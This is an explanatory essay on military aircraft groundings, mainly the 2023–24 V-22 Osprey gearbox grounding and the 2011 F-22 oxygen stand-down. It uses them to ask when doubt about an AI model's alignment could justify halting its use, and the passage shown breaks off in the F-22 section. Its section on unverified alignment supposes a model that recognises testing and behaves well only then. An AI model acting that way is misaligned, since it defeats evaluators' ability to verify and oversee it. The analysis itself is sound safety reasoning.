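# Military groundings of suspect systems and what they imply for withdrawing AI

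## What a military grounding is and how it is decided

A military grounding is an order to stop flying all aircraft of a type, or a defined part of the fleet, until they meet stated conditions. Armed forces ground aircraft when they doubt that the aircraft are safe, sometimes before anyone knows what is wrong, and they have grounded aircraft they badly needed. The US military stopped flying its V-22 Osprey transports for three months in 2023–24 after a fatal crash, and its F-22 fighters for four months in 2011 after pilots reported symptoms of oxygen shortage. In 2026 the US Defense Department moved to stop using an AI model, Anthropic's Claude. These events raise the question of whether doubt about an AI model's alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues what its developers and users intend) could lead to a similar halt.

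People use "grounded" for almost any pause in flying, but the pauses differ in who orders them and what ends them, so discussing them requires more specific terms.

### Grounding, stand-down, restriction, withdrawal

Most of the examples involve the V-22, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. On 6 December 2023, a week after one crashed off Japan, Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), the Navy organisation responsible for the airworthiness of naval aircraft, issued a grounding bulletin for every variant. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *V-22 Osprey Grounding* (2023), early evidence suggested that a component might have failed, but the underlying cause was still unknown. This was a grounding in the strict sense because it covered the whole type and lasted until NAVAIR issued a new clearance to fly.

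The same day, the general in charge of the Air Force's own V-22s also ordered a halt, which Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC commander directs CV-22 operational standdown* describes as a way to give investigators time and space. A stand-down is a halt in operations that a commander orders, usually to investigate or retrain. It can keep aircraft on the ground as a grounding does, but a commander can also order one when no particular machine is under suspicion. In June 2022, after a run of fatal accidents, the Navy halted all its aircraft that were not on deployment, calling it a "safety pause". FLYING's *Navy Aviation Under ‘Safety Pause’ Following String of Crashes* gives the purpose as a review of risk management and some training.

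A restriction limits how crews may use a system (how high, how far, for which tasks) and either replaces a halt or follows one. NAVAIR's airworthiness manual (2016) treats restrictions as temporary measures, distinct from groundings, for use while engineers work on a lasting fix. A restriction notice should state the limit, the reason for it and the conditions that would lift it. NAVAIR (2024) also restricted some V-22s in December 2024. It told units to check how many hours each aircraft's gearboxes had flown, and put extra controls on aircraft whose gearboxes had flown fewer than a set number of hours. The other aircraft continued under existing rules.

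A permanent withdrawal differs from a grounding in that it sets no conditions for return to service, meaning the decision to resume use and the terms attached to it. The force plans to do without the system from then on. A grounding whose conditions are never met amounts to a withdrawal, but the two can be distinguished at the time of the order by whether someone has written down what resuming use would require.

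### Who can order a halt

Two kinds of official can stop a US military aircraft from flying, and they look at different things.

Every Navy and Marine Corps aircraft needs a flight clearance, the technical authority's formal permission to fly an aircraft type within set limits. According to NAVAIR, the clearance gives assurance of airworthiness and confirms that the right officials have identified and accepted the safety risks. It covers only the configuration and limits written into it, so a change to the flight control software, for example, can require a new one. A tiltrotor such as the V-22 needs a clearance even to turn its rotors on the ground. The commander of NAVAIR holds this technical authority for the whole Department of the Navy and delegates the daily work to an airworthiness directorate.

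NAVAIR also has a set procedure for deciding whether to halt use of a system. Under its instruction on grounding bulletins, the U.S. Navy's *Research and Engineering Technical Review of Risk Process and Procedures* (2005), engineers review the risk and then make a recommendation. The procedure also covers stopping missile launches and barring the use of munitions or support equipment. The 2005 revision brought the fleet, meaning the people who use the equipment, into decisions about accepting risk on systems already in service.

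The other official is the operational commander. A flight clearance permits flight in the engineering sense. NAVAIR's manual states explicitly that a clearance does not authorise anyone to operate the aircraft, so somebody in the chain of command still has to decide to fly. The manual also allows clearances where questions about airworthiness remain open, mostly for test flights and certain drones. In these cases, once engineers have documented and mitigated the risks, the decision to fly becomes operational.

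The head of Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, directed the F-22 stand-down of 3 May 2011 as a precaution, according to the U.S. Air Force's *F-22 fleet to resume flight operations*. The order came from a commander rather than from the Air Force's technical authority. A bulletin from the USAF Airworthiness Office allows that authority to issue a design-based certificate or flight release only after the program manager has documented the acceptance of safety risks.

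This arrangement makes it easier to stop flying than to resume, because either official can halt flights alone but both must agree to restart them. When NAVAIR lifted the V-22 grounding on 8 March 2024, the Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force each still had to carry out its own return plan (NAVAIR, 2024). The Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff approved the F-22's return, so the decision to resume was made at a higher level than the decision to stop.

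### The risk matrix, and who signs

Both kinds of official rely on a common method for grading danger, set out in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that engineers know as MIL-STD-882E. The edition in force is the 2012 text as amended by Change 1 in September 2023. A catalogue entry for the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists that version as active and most current, and an Air Force test centre cites it in a local supplement of May 2026, Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). A conference briefing hosted by NDIA, a defence industry association, links Change 1 to a plan for reducing harm to civilians and mentions preparations to ask outside standards bodies whether they could write or adapt a standard for the department.

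The method begins with a hazard, a condition that could lead to an accident, and asks how bad the accident would be. There are four severity levels:

- Catastrophic: the accident could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost between $1 million and $10 million.
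- Marginal: it could cost someone a day or more of work, do moderate reversible environmental damage, or cost between $100,000 and $1 million.
- Negligible: anything smaller.

These levels are different from mishap classes, which grade accidents that have already happened. In US military aviation, the classes run from A, the worst, to D. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* defines a Class A mishap as one that involves a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2.5 million in costs. The two scales use different cost thresholds, so an accident that does $5 million of damage and hurts nobody is Class A, but a hazard that threatens the same accident is rated only Critical.

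Next comes probability, in five levels from Frequent to Improbable, plus a sixth, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. Engineers should use real failure rates where they have them. Where they don't, they fall back on verbal descriptions. Unless the hazard is gone, severity and probability together give a risk level:

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
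|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

In an invented example, engineers discover that a hydraulic line could chafe through and leave the pilot without control. People could die, so the severity is Catastrophic. The engineers think the failure is unlikely but possible during the life of any one aircraft, so the probability is Remote. Together, these ratings give the code 1D and a risk level of Serious.

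The risk level determines who must accept the risk. Risk acceptance is a named official's recorded decision to operate with a known hazard that nobody has removed, and it must come before people or equipment are exposed to the hazard. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, the program manager accepts Medium and Low risks, an official at the level of program executive officer (who oversees several programs) accepts Serious ones, and the service's top acquisition executive accepts High ones. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must formally agree first. The hydraulic line's risk is Serious, so the decision belongs to the program executive officer. If the engineers had called the probability Occasional, the decision would have gone to the acquisition executive, and if they had called it Improbable, the program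 manager could have accepted the risk.

"Remote" also sounds safer than it is, because the Department of Defense defines it for a whole fleet, as opposed to a single aircraft, as "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur". The official who accepts the risk from the hydraulic line is therefore accepting that a fatal accident can reasonably be expected somewhere in the fleet.

No cell in the matrix requires an aircraft to stop flying. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, which is close to circular, and the acquisition executive can accept even a High risk if the users agree. Known hazards can therefore remain unresolved for years. The median age of 28 unresolved V-22 risk assessments was about nine years, according to House testimony by Diana Moldafsky of the Government Accountability Office, the audit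 agency of Congress (Moldafsky, 2026, *Osprey Aircraft*), and the V-22 flew for most of that time.

The matrix matters to groundings mainly because an official's acceptance of a risk can go out of date. If accident reports show that a hazard is more likely than the official believed, someone has to accept the revised risk. After a crash with no known cause, nobody can estimate that risk with confidence. An official can then either accept an estimate that might be badly wrong or ground the aircraft until there is a better one.

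### The decision as an inequality

The rules leave that choice to judgement, but the logic behind it fits on one line. Halt when the loss expected from continuing during the inquiry exceeds the cost of going without the system for that time:

p × h × m > C

Here p is the probability of an accident per flight hour, h is the number of hours the fleet would fly before the inquiry ends, m is the loss from one accident in lives, aircraft and money, and C is the loss from not having the system for the same period. The left side closely resembles "Expected Future Losses", an estimate the U.S. Air Force requires in an airworthiness bulletin. The bulletin defines it as the expected loss from a risk over a specified period of exposure and separates it from the risk of any single flight.

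A made-up example shows how an unknown cause affects the left side. Suppose that after a crash the engineers are 90% confident it was a freak event and the true rate is one crash per million flight hours, but see a 10% chance that the whole fleet has a defect and the rate is one per 5,000. The weighted average of the two rates gives a p of about one in 48,000. If the fleet would fly 10,000 hours during a three-month inquiry, the expected loss is about 0.2 crashes. If the engineers were certain the crash was a freak event, it would be 0.01. Almost all of the expected loss comes from an explanation they think is probably false, so a halt can make sense long before anyone has shown that an aircraft is defective.

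In this example, a halt is worthwhile if three months without the aircraft does less than a fifth of the harm of a crash. That harm includes missions not flown, the dangers of whatever replaces the aircraft, and the skills that crews lose. When the F-22s returned, instructors and flight leads had to regain their proficiency before the other pilots could start.

Dependence affects this side. A force depends on a system if losing it would stop or degrade missions because no adequate substitute is at hand. If the force has other transports to spare, C might be a twentieth of a crash, and the aircraft should stop flying. If nothing else can reach the places it serves, C might be half a crash, and the same evidence supports flying on. A heavily used system also flies more hours, which raises the left side, so dependence can also favour grounding. Dependence does not rule out a halt. NAVAIR described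 the V-22 as integral to national defence in the same statement that announced the end of its grounding.

A restriction can be better than either flying freely or halting flights. Suppose a limit on manoeuvres removes three-quarters of the danger, and the lost usefulness is as bad as 0.05 crashes. The total harm is then equivalent to about 0.1 crashes, which is less than the harm from flying freely or from any halt that is worse than 0.1 crashes. But engineers need some idea of when the danger arises to write a useful restriction. If they don't know the root cause (the underlying reason for a failure, as distinct from the part that failed), they may not know which manoeuvres to forbid.

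All of these quantities are estimates. Engineers know most about p and commanders know most about C, though a commander who needs the aircraft next week has an obvious reason to estimate C high. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's rules forbid excluding a hazard because nobody can quantify it. Under the same rules, a probability is meaningless unless it comes with a period of exposure, which h provides above.

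### Alignment and unverified alignment

For an AI model, the doubt is about alignment, which means that the model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. A model's alignment is unverified when available methods have neither demonstrated nor disproved it, so a model with unverified alignment may turn out to be well aligned. Verification here means producing evidence that a system meets its safety requirements, which is more than having seen no failure yet. This distinction applies to aircraft too, but it matters more for a model. A hydraulic line wears the same way whether or not an inspector is present, so uneventful flying hours count as evidence about it. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then, in which case a clean record is much weaker evidence about p.

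## The 2023–24 V-22 Osprey grounding

The V-22 has an engine at each wingtip, in a housing that tilts up for take-off and forward for cruising. Each engine turns a large rotor, which also serves as a propeller, through a proprotor gearbox. If one gearbox stops turning its rotor, the aircraft loses lift on that side and rolls over. Two faults in these gearboxes, one in the clutch and one in the gears, led to crashes that killed thirteen people in 2022 and 2023. Engineers had known of clutch trouble and of flaws in the gear steel for more than a decade. NAVAIR responded to the clutch fault by limiting how long one part could stay in service, and to the gear failure by grounding every V-22 for three months.

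### The gearbox, the clutch and the steel

An engine spins far faster than a rotor can, so the gearbox reduces the speed and increases the turning force. Power enters through the input quill assembly, which connects the engine to the gearbox and includes the clutch. It then passes through a train of gears to two planetary stages, in which small pinion gears circle a central "sun" gear. The high-speed stage has five pinions and the low-speed stage has six, which gives some redundancy. According to The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication* (2024), tests and earlier failures had shown that a gearbox could keep running with a cracked pinion, as long as the fragments damaged nothing else.

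A shaft through the wing joins the two gearboxes so that one engine can drive both rotors if the other fails. When a clutch slips, power crosses over from the other engine, and a huge spike of torque runs through the drive system when the clutch suddenly grips again, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* (2026). This is called a hard clutch engagement, and it can damage the drive train so badly that the pilots lose control.

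The gear problem starts when the steel is made. Manufacturers melt the alloy, X-53, twice in a vacuum to remove impurities, but some microscopic specks of foreign material, called inclusions, remain. They are often too small for existing inspection methods to find. Each turn of the gear loads and unloads the steel, and the stress concentrates around the inclusion. A crack can start there and lengthen slightly with every turn until the remaining metal breaks. One materials engineer told The Air Current that the problem was like a single raisin in a loaf of bread the size of a car. Any one slice is unlikely to contain it, but someone who keeps making toast will eventually find it. Bell, which builds the V-22 with Boeing, could therefore estimate how often gears would crack across the fleet, but could not tell which aircraft had the defective ones.

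A cracking gear usually sheds flakes of metal into the oil, where magnetic detectors catch them. The system tries to burn off small flakes with an electric current, and the crew sees a "chip burn" advisory. If repeated attempts fail, the crew gets a more serious warning, a chips caution.

### A time limit on the clutch

The V-22 program first saw a hard clutch engagement in 2010 and rated the risk 1D, meaning Catastrophic severity and Remote probability. It redesigned the clutch and updated its procedures and simulators without fully understanding how the part failed. The Air Current reported that NAVAIR's reviewers later concluded the program had no effective protection until 2023.

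On 8 June 2022, a double hard clutch engagement brought down a Marine V-22 near El Centro, California, killing all five people aboard. Marine Corps investigators could not establish the root cause. They did notice that hard clutch engagements had happened on aircraft whose input quills had flown more than 800 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025). Both quills on the crashed aircraft had flown more than 2,000 hours.

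NAVAIR set an 800-hour limit on a clutch-related part of the V-22. In February 2023, an undisclosed number of V-22s across the three services had to stop flying until that part was replaced (Losey, 2023, *Undisclosed number of Ospreys grounded until clutch-related part fixed*). This grounded only part of the fleet, and any unit could meet the condition for flying again once it had the spare.

The limit rested on a correlation, but it seems to have worked. Vice Admiral John Dougherty, who commands NAVAIR, and Brigadier General David Walsh, who oversees the V-22 program, told Congress in *V-22 Program Update* (2026) that the fleet had flown more than 127,000 hours under the limit without an incident. Dougherty's predecessor, Vice Admiral Carl Chebi, had counted 19 hard clutch events by June 2024, when the fleet had flown roughly 700,000 hours. At that rate, 127,000 hours should bring three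 or four more, and the chance of none would be about 3 per cent. The events had also become more frequent in 2022, so luck is even less likely to explain their absence.

### The crash off Yakushima

On 29 November 2023, an Air Force V-22 was flying from mainland Japan towards Okinawa for an exercise. According to The Air Current's reconstruction of the flight from investigation records, the crew received a chip burn advisory about 40 minutes after a refuelling stop, a second 23 seconds later, and a third 12 minutes after that.

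Under the rules at the time, three advisories meant "land as soon as practical", which let the pilot choose where and when. He decided to continue towards Okinawa, 300 nautical miles away over open water, while the crew watched for other symptoms such as a change in oil temperature. He had once seen about a hundred chip burns within 15 minutes, all from one sliver of metal.

Two more advisories came, then a chips caution, which meant "land as soon as possible". The pilot turned for the airfield on Yakushima, about 15 minutes away, although three closer islands had a runway or a helipad. The aircraft held for other traffic near the airfield. Metal flakes had overwhelmed the chip detector, and a message then appeared that it had failed. This reassured the pilot because it suggested that the earlier warnings had been false. The gearbox broke as the aircraft tilted its rotors up to land, 49 minutes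 after the first advisory. The aircraft turned over twice and hit the sea, killing all eight people aboard.

A pinion in the high-speed stage had cracked through. At least one fragment wedged in the surrounding gears and stripped the teeth from the sun gear, which cut all power to the left rotor. Engineers found inclusions within the permitted size in the pinion. The later damage had destroyed any evidence of where the crack began. They suspected that an inclusion had caused it but could not rule out another manufacturing defect or debris in the gearbox.

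The Air Force's accident board, under Brigadier General Michael Conley, found two causes: the gearbox failure and the pilot's decision to fly past places where he could have landed. The second finding fairly describes what happened, but it is harsh on the pilot, because the flight manual gave him discretion and nobody had told V-22 crews that cracked gears had been producing these same warnings for ten years. The sensors on board had begun recording vibration five minutes before the first advisory, but ground crews could download the data only after the aircraft landed.

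### Ten earlier failures and no halt

NAVAIR and Bell had known about inclusions in X-53 since 2011. In the decade before the crash, ten V-22 components failed in flight from the same kind of defect, according to unpublished documents that The Air Current reviewed. All ten failures produced chips and cockpit alerts, and the aircraft landed safely. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025) notes that NAVAIR has since counted 22 gear cracks from inclusions going back to 2006, which is a broader category over a longer period than the ten in-flight failures.

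In 2014, Bell's engineers had also calculated the risk by multiplying the rate of inclusion cracks by the chance that a crack would destroy the aircraft before the crew could land. Nobody could measure that chance, because a damaged gearbox might last minutes or hours, so the engineers assumed 50 per cent. Their results ranged from one catastrophic failure per ten million flight hours to more than one per million, compared with a standard of one per billion for airliners.

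In 2020 assessors included in their estimate the time aircraft spend over open water, where a crew may have nowhere to land. They expected Navy V-22s to spend 80 per cent of their flight time there, which raised the Navy's figure to nearly eight per million. A 2022 assessment halved the assumed time over water, covered only one batch-related defect in the steel, and gave a rating of Medium.

Nobody stopped the aircraft partly because the estimated risk did not justify it. The accident counts and rates in the Congressional Research Service's report imply that Marine and Air Force V-22s together fly about 52,000 hours a year. At one catastrophic failure per million hours, three months of flying would lead to about 0.013 expected crashes. A three-month halt would therefore have made sense only if going without the V-22 for that time did less than about 1.3 per cent as much harm as a crash. The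 crash does not show that the estimate was badly wrong, since one fatal gear failure in roughly 700,000 hours is close to the upper part of the 2014 range.

A halt would also have had no obvious end. Inspectors could not find the inclusions, and audits of the steel suppliers found nothing wrong. Bell had no concrete fix to propose in 2014, though it noted that better vibration monitoring might catch a slow crack. NAVAIR therefore could not have set a condition for return that anyone could meet within months. Ten safe landings in a row were also evidence that crews usually had time to land if they did so promptly.

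The crash changed the estimate because the failure was new. Investigators knew of seven earlier pinion failures from confirmed or suspected inclusions, all in the low-speed stage. Chebi told Congress that NAVAIR had "never seen" the kind of failure that occurred in this crash in the V-22. Engineers therefore had no record from which to judge how soon it might happen again or whether every aircraft had the same defect. In that situation, even a small chance of a fleet-wide fault can account for most of the expected loss.

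NAVAIR grounded the whole V-22 fleet a week after the Yakushima crash, once early evidence pointed to a failed part. The deaths in three V-22 crashes over the previous 20 months had not been enough to prompt a fleet-wide grounding, and investigators attributed two of those crashes to pilot error.

Despite the numbers, the program office was wrong to keep the assessments largely to itself. Bell's figures were based on the assumption that crews would land promptly after a chip warning, but the flight manual let them keep flying. Conley found that the office had not adequately communicated the assessments to the services, which limited their chances to add their own precautions. The office also skipped the formal step that should have alerted the services to the risk. Asked whether the Air Force had accepted the Serious risks from 2014 and 2020, the V-22 program's safety chief answered that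 "those risks were not processed". According to The Aviationist, the program formally accepted the overall inclusion risk only in March 2024, the month the fleet returned to flight. A halt before the crash was probably unjustified, but a warning to crews and a stricter landing rule would have imposed very little burden.

### Return without a root cause

When NAVAIR lifted the grounding on 8 March 2024, it knew which part had failed but not why. The Air Current's account of the return shows that most of the new controls dealt with what happens after a gear begins to crack:

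- Crews received briefings on the causes of the crash and new emergency procedures.
- Units checked logbooks and serial numbers to find parts that had passed their permitted life.
- Crews ran the drive system on the ground to verify that it worked properly.
- Planners had to limit the flight time to a diversion airfield, in practice to 30 minutes.

The Air Force also now tells crews to "land as soon as practical" after one chip burn and "land as soon as possible" after two. On the Yakushima flight the second advisory came 23 seconds after the first, so the new rule would have sent the crew to the nearest safe landing place almost at once, which would probably have saved them. It would not save a crew whose gearbox lasted only ten minutes after the first chip. The engineers had already said that they could not predict how long a damaged gearbox would run, so the choice of thirty minutes is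 a judgement about acceptable odds.

Between January and March 2024, NAVAIR's logbook check also found that units had been flying with more than 40 safety-critical components that had exceeded their airworthiness limits. No one has reported that these parts contributed to the crash.

Each service then resumed flying at its own pace. The Marine Corps took 17 squadrons through basic flying skills, advanced training and then preparation for specific deployments. The Air Force began with simulators, safety briefings and maintenance records, then spent months on flight training. *Air Force to deploy Ospreys in weeks as post-crash groundings lift* (Losey, 2024) reported that its special operations command was still weeks away from deploying V-22s in September, half a year after the clearance. The Navy set conditions rather than dates for its return and kept flying older transports in the meantime.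 *US, Japanese forces to resume Osprey flights in Japan after crash* (Yamaguchi, 2024) reported that flights in Japan, where the crash had alarmed residents, resumed in March but at first only around the aircraft's bases.

The remaining restrictions were disruptive. A Marine Corps official told Congress in April 2024 that the initial limits had hampered about 75 per cent of the Marines' assault support. Chebi nevertheless said in June that he would not certify unrestricted flight until he was satisfied with the fixes, and that he did not expect to do so before mid-2025.

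### The failure of November 2024

On 20 November 2024, a gear failed in another Air Force V-22, near Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico. The crew landed safely. Investigators traced the failure to impurities in the metal and credited the crew with limiting the damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage*.

Chebi halted flights again in December. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a brief return of the fleet-wide grounding, but an Air Force spokeswoman told Defense News that some V-22s had kept flying necessary missions (Air Force Times, 2024). On 20 December NAVAIR cleared the fleet to fly, with extra controls on low-hours gearboxes.

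Those controls came from engineers' finding that most inclusion-related gear failures happened early in a gear's life. A gear with a dangerous inclusion in a heavily loaded spot tends to crack soon, so one that has run for many hours is less likely to have such an inclusion. Clutches, by contrast, became more dangerous with age, which is why NAVAIR replaced old clutches but restricted new gears. Breaking Defense's *V-22s cleared to fly following operational pause* cites one source as saying that pilots must also keep to certain altitudes and plan routes that allow a safe landing if something breaks. NAVAIR has not published the threshold in hours.

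The second halt lasted weeks rather than months. By then NAVAIR had a suspected failure mechanism, landing rules and data on which gears were of concern, so it could replace the halt with a restriction on part of the fleet.

### The steel replacement and the remaining restrictions

The lasting fix is steel melted three times instead of twice. A December 2024 NAVAIR risk assessment, reviewed by The Air Current, estimated that it would reduce inclusion-related failures by 85 per cent. The assessment still rated the remaining risk as Serious "for the foreseeable future", because the expected rate of catastrophic failures would not fall below one per million flight hours.

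Together, those two figures imply an alarming rate of catastrophic failure. If catastrophic failures fall in the same proportion as inclusion failures generally, and the rate is still at least one per million after an 85 per cent cut, it must have been at least 6.7 per million before. That is several times the rate in most of Bell's 2014 estimates. The fleet's actual record is better than that, so the assessment may have used cautious assumptions, but it still shows how much the official estimate had risen.

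The first gearboxes with the new steel reached the fleet in January 2026. Officials have given conflicting dates for the last ones. Walsh told a congressman in February that all V-22s would have new gearboxes by 2027. NAVAIR's review of the program gave 2033, and Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades*, from August 2026, gives January 2033 as the Marine Corps' completion date. The later date fits the production rate much better. The factory delivers 12 gearboxes a month and each aircraft needs two, so equipping the services' 417 aircraft (Dougherty and Walsh's count) would take almost six years.

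The clutch fix will take about as long. Dougherty expects the first redesigned input quill assemblies in late 2027, and Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reports a 2034 target for completing the change. Some accounts give 2034 as the date for the whole gearbox, presumably because it includes the input quill.

In late 2026 the V-22 is still flying under a conditional return, with the 30-minute rule as the main limit. Three Navy V-22s deployed on the carrier George H.W. Bush under flight limits in March 2026, according to McDonald (2026), in *CMV-22B Ospreys deploy with Bush despite flight restrictions*. Defense Daily's *V-22s to Resume Restriction-Free Flight a Year Later Than Initially Projected* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new expected date for lifting the restrictions. Unless production speeds up, the factory will have delivered enough new gearboxes for about a third of the fleet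 by then. Either unrestricted flight will start with those aircraft, or NAVAIR will have to lift limits on aircraft that still have gearboxes made from the old steel.

### The reviews of December 2025

NAVAIR began a review of the whole V-22 program in September 2023, two months before the Yakushima crash. It published the review in December 2025, on the same day that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its own report. Both agencies blamed the program for leaving known dangers unresolved.

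NAVAIR's reviewers counted 12 Class A mishaps in four years and found that failed parts contributed to seven of them. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) quotes their finding that the program office had already recorded the relevant risks in its database but had not dealt with them in time, with "catastrophic outcomes in 5 of the 12 mishaps".

The reviewers also listed 12 unresolved catastrophic risks rated 1D, more than for any other Navy aircraft. The F-35 fighter had more unresolved catastrophic risks, but only two rated 1D. Six of the V-22's 12 risks had already materialised in 74 in-flight events, three of which were catastrophic.

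A dozen such risks are more dangerous together than their individual ratings suggest. A 1D rating means that the program expects a catastrophic outcome at least once per million flight hours. Even at that minimum rate, twelve independent risks would together produce a catastrophe about every 83,000 hours, or roughly every year and a half at the rate Marine and Air Force V-22s fly. Yet officials assess and accept each risk separately. NAVAIR's reviewers found that the command enforces its standards strictly when it first certifies an aircraft but does not regularly check whether accumulating risks have undermined the certification. An aircraft could therefore become steadily more dangerous without any single risk prompting officials to ground it.

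GAO's findings were similar. Moldafsky told Congress that in June 2025 the program office still had 34 of 79 risk assessments open or under observation. Six of these concerned general hazards such as bird strikes. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years, and 17 of them had been unresolved for between six and 14 years. Officials blamed shifting funding, difficult engineering and the problem of co-ordinating three services with different fleets.

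GAO found that human error during flight operations accounted for 138 of the 242 reported causes of serious V-22 accidents, and failures of parts or systems accounted for 73. One accident can have several causes. Both kinds contributed to the Yakushima crash, and officials said that they often occur together.

NAVAIR maintains that the V-22 is airworthy "under established controls" (NAVAIR, 2025). Dougherty and Walsh reported that the services had closed 24 of the review's 32 recommendations by February 2026. GAO still listed all five of its own recommendations as open in July.

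### How dangerous is the V-22?

Marine Corps officials reply that the V-22's safety record is comparable to that of their other aircraft. Their claim is defensible, because the comparison depends on which accidents one counts. The figures below are accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The first column comes from the Congressional Research Service and the other two from Moldafsky.

| Aircraft | Class A in flight, 2015–24 | Class A and B, 2015–22 | Class A and B, 2023–24 |
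|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps V-22 | 2.56 | 8.58 | 13.93 |
| All Marine Corps aircraft | 2.67 | – | – |
| Air Force V-22 | 11.55 | 50.58 | 88.74 |
| All Air Force aircraft | 1.65 | – | – |

The Marine Corps V-22 has a slightly lower rate of Class A mishaps than the Marine average. GAO also counted Class B mishaps, which cause at least $600,000 of damage or put several people in hospital, and compared the last two years with the previous eight. The combined rate rose by 62 per cent for the Marine Corps V-22 and 75 per cent for the Air Force V-22.

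GAO had good reason to count Class B mishaps as well as Class A. Class A mishaps are rare, and the Marine figure rests on only 11 of them. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.3 to 4.6, so it cannot distinguish an unusually safe aircraft from a fairly dangerous one. Adding Class B enlarges the sample and includes some accidents in which a part failure was expensive but the crew landed. Those accidents might have given warning of the Yakushima crash.

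But a measure based on repair bills makes any aircraft with expensive parts look worse, whether or not those parts endanger anyone. Some of GAO's comparisons are also weaker than they sound. Moldafsky testified that the Marine V-22 had one of the ten highest accident rates in nine years out of ten, but the comparison covered only 21 types of aircraft, so being in the top ten means little more than being in the worse half.

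The CH-53E heavy helicopter, at 5.49 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, raises the Marine average and makes the V-22 look better by comparison. The Marines' AH-1Z and UH-1Y helicopters had rates of 0.81 and 1.54.

The Air Force's V-22s have a poor record whichever accident class is used. Their Class A rate was seven times that of Air Force aircraft as a whole, and their combined rate was the worst of 37 Air Force types in five of nine years. The Air Force flies them on long special operations missions, often into dusty and improvised landing sites. The Marine version has the same basic gearbox, so the gap between the two services' rates, 2.56 and 11.55, is probably due more to how they use the aircraft than to the gears.

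Neither measure could have settled whether to ground the fleet. A Class A rate of 2.56 per 100,000 hours is about 26 per million, while the estimates for catastrophic gear failure ran from a fraction of one per million to perhaps seven or eight. The accident rate could therefore look ordinary even when the gears had a defect serious enough to kill everyone aboard, as it did for ten years.

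## The 2011 F-22 stand-down

When NAVAIR grounded the V-22, eight people had died and investigators had signs of a failed part. The US Air Force had much less evidence when it stopped flying its F-22 fighters on 3 May 2011. A few pilots had become dizzy or confused in flight, which are symptoms of hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen), and engineers could not find anything wrong with the aircraft. They had still not found the cause when the F-22s flew again 20 weeks later.

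### Oxygen from engine air

Older fighters carry liquid oxygen, which ground crews top up. The F-22 makes its own oxygen from air compressed by the engine. According to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Report on Aircraft Oxygen Generation* (2012), heat exchangers cool this air, which then passes through canisters of zeolite, a material that traps nitrogen under pressure and releases it when the pressure drops. The system vents the nitrogen overboard and cycles three canisters to maintain a steady flow of gas that can reach 94 per cent oxygen. A regulator feeds the gas to the pilot's mask and inflates a vest that helps the pilot breathe in hard turns.

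Most other fighters mix the pilot's oxygen with cockpit air. The F-22's designers expected it to fly where chemical and biological weapons had been used, so they had the pilot breathe the oxygen supply undiluted and at slightly raised pressure to keep contaminated cockpit air out of the mask. Retired General Gregory Martin, who led the Advisory Board's study, explained this choice in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing on Update on the Study of Systems Safety Issues* (2012). The constant pressure later turned out to be a large part of the problem.

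If the aircraft's cooling system shuts down, the oxygen generator gets no air and the pilot's supply stops. The original design had a standby supply, but the life-support team removed it in 1992 to save about 15 pounds. The team reasoned that the pilot would still have an emergency bottle on the ejection seat. It also counted on a bypass that another team was designing to keep air flowing to the generator, but that team then dropped the bypass.

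The program's safety labels made this mistake easier. An item was "safety critical" if its failure alone could kill the pilot, but only "safety significant" if something else backed it up. The generator, the standby supply and the emergency bottle each got the lower label because of the other two. Martin told Congress that people below the F-22's chief engineer could therefore decide to remove the standby supply (House Armed Services Committee, *F-22 Pilot Physiological Issues*, 2013).

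The F-22's only emergency oxygen was a bottle that held five to 20 minutes' worth. To turn it on, the pilot had to pull a small ring that was hard to find and harder to pull in winter gloves and clothing. The low-oxygen warning light came on only after a 12-second delay. Every other aircraft with an oxygen generator had either a backup supply or a reservoir of breathable air.

### The incidents before the halt

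Between 2003 and spring 2008, F-22 pilots reported six physiological incidents, and investigators explained all of them. The unexplained ones began in April 2008.

Official counts of incidents over the next three years differ. *F-22 scientific board findings announced pilot safety is priority* (Gettle, 2012) quotes Martin as counting 14 incidents up to May 2011, ten of them with no known root cause. The U.S. Air Force announcement of the return to flight gives 12. Major General Charles Lyon, Air Combat Command's director of operations, gave 13 in his written testimony. Most likely, 14 is the total and 12 is the number left after investigators found causes for two. Martin's figure of ten suggests that officials did not fully agree on which cases they had explained.

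The F-22 fleet had flown about 100,000 hours by then, so Martin's count means one unexplained incident per 10,000 hours, or about one per 9,000 flights. The fleet's overall rate of hypoxia events was high but not extreme, at 13 per 100,000 hours, compared with 7.5 for the F-16 and 1.8 for the F-15E. The F-22 stood out because of its unexplained incidents. In other aircraft, investigators could usually identify a broken part, a blocked hose or a faulty mask.

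Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Return* (2011) reports that one pilot clipped a tree while landing at Elmendorf, the F-22 base in Alaska, and later could not remember doing so. Other incidents happened at altitudes where a pilot would not normally run short of oxygen.

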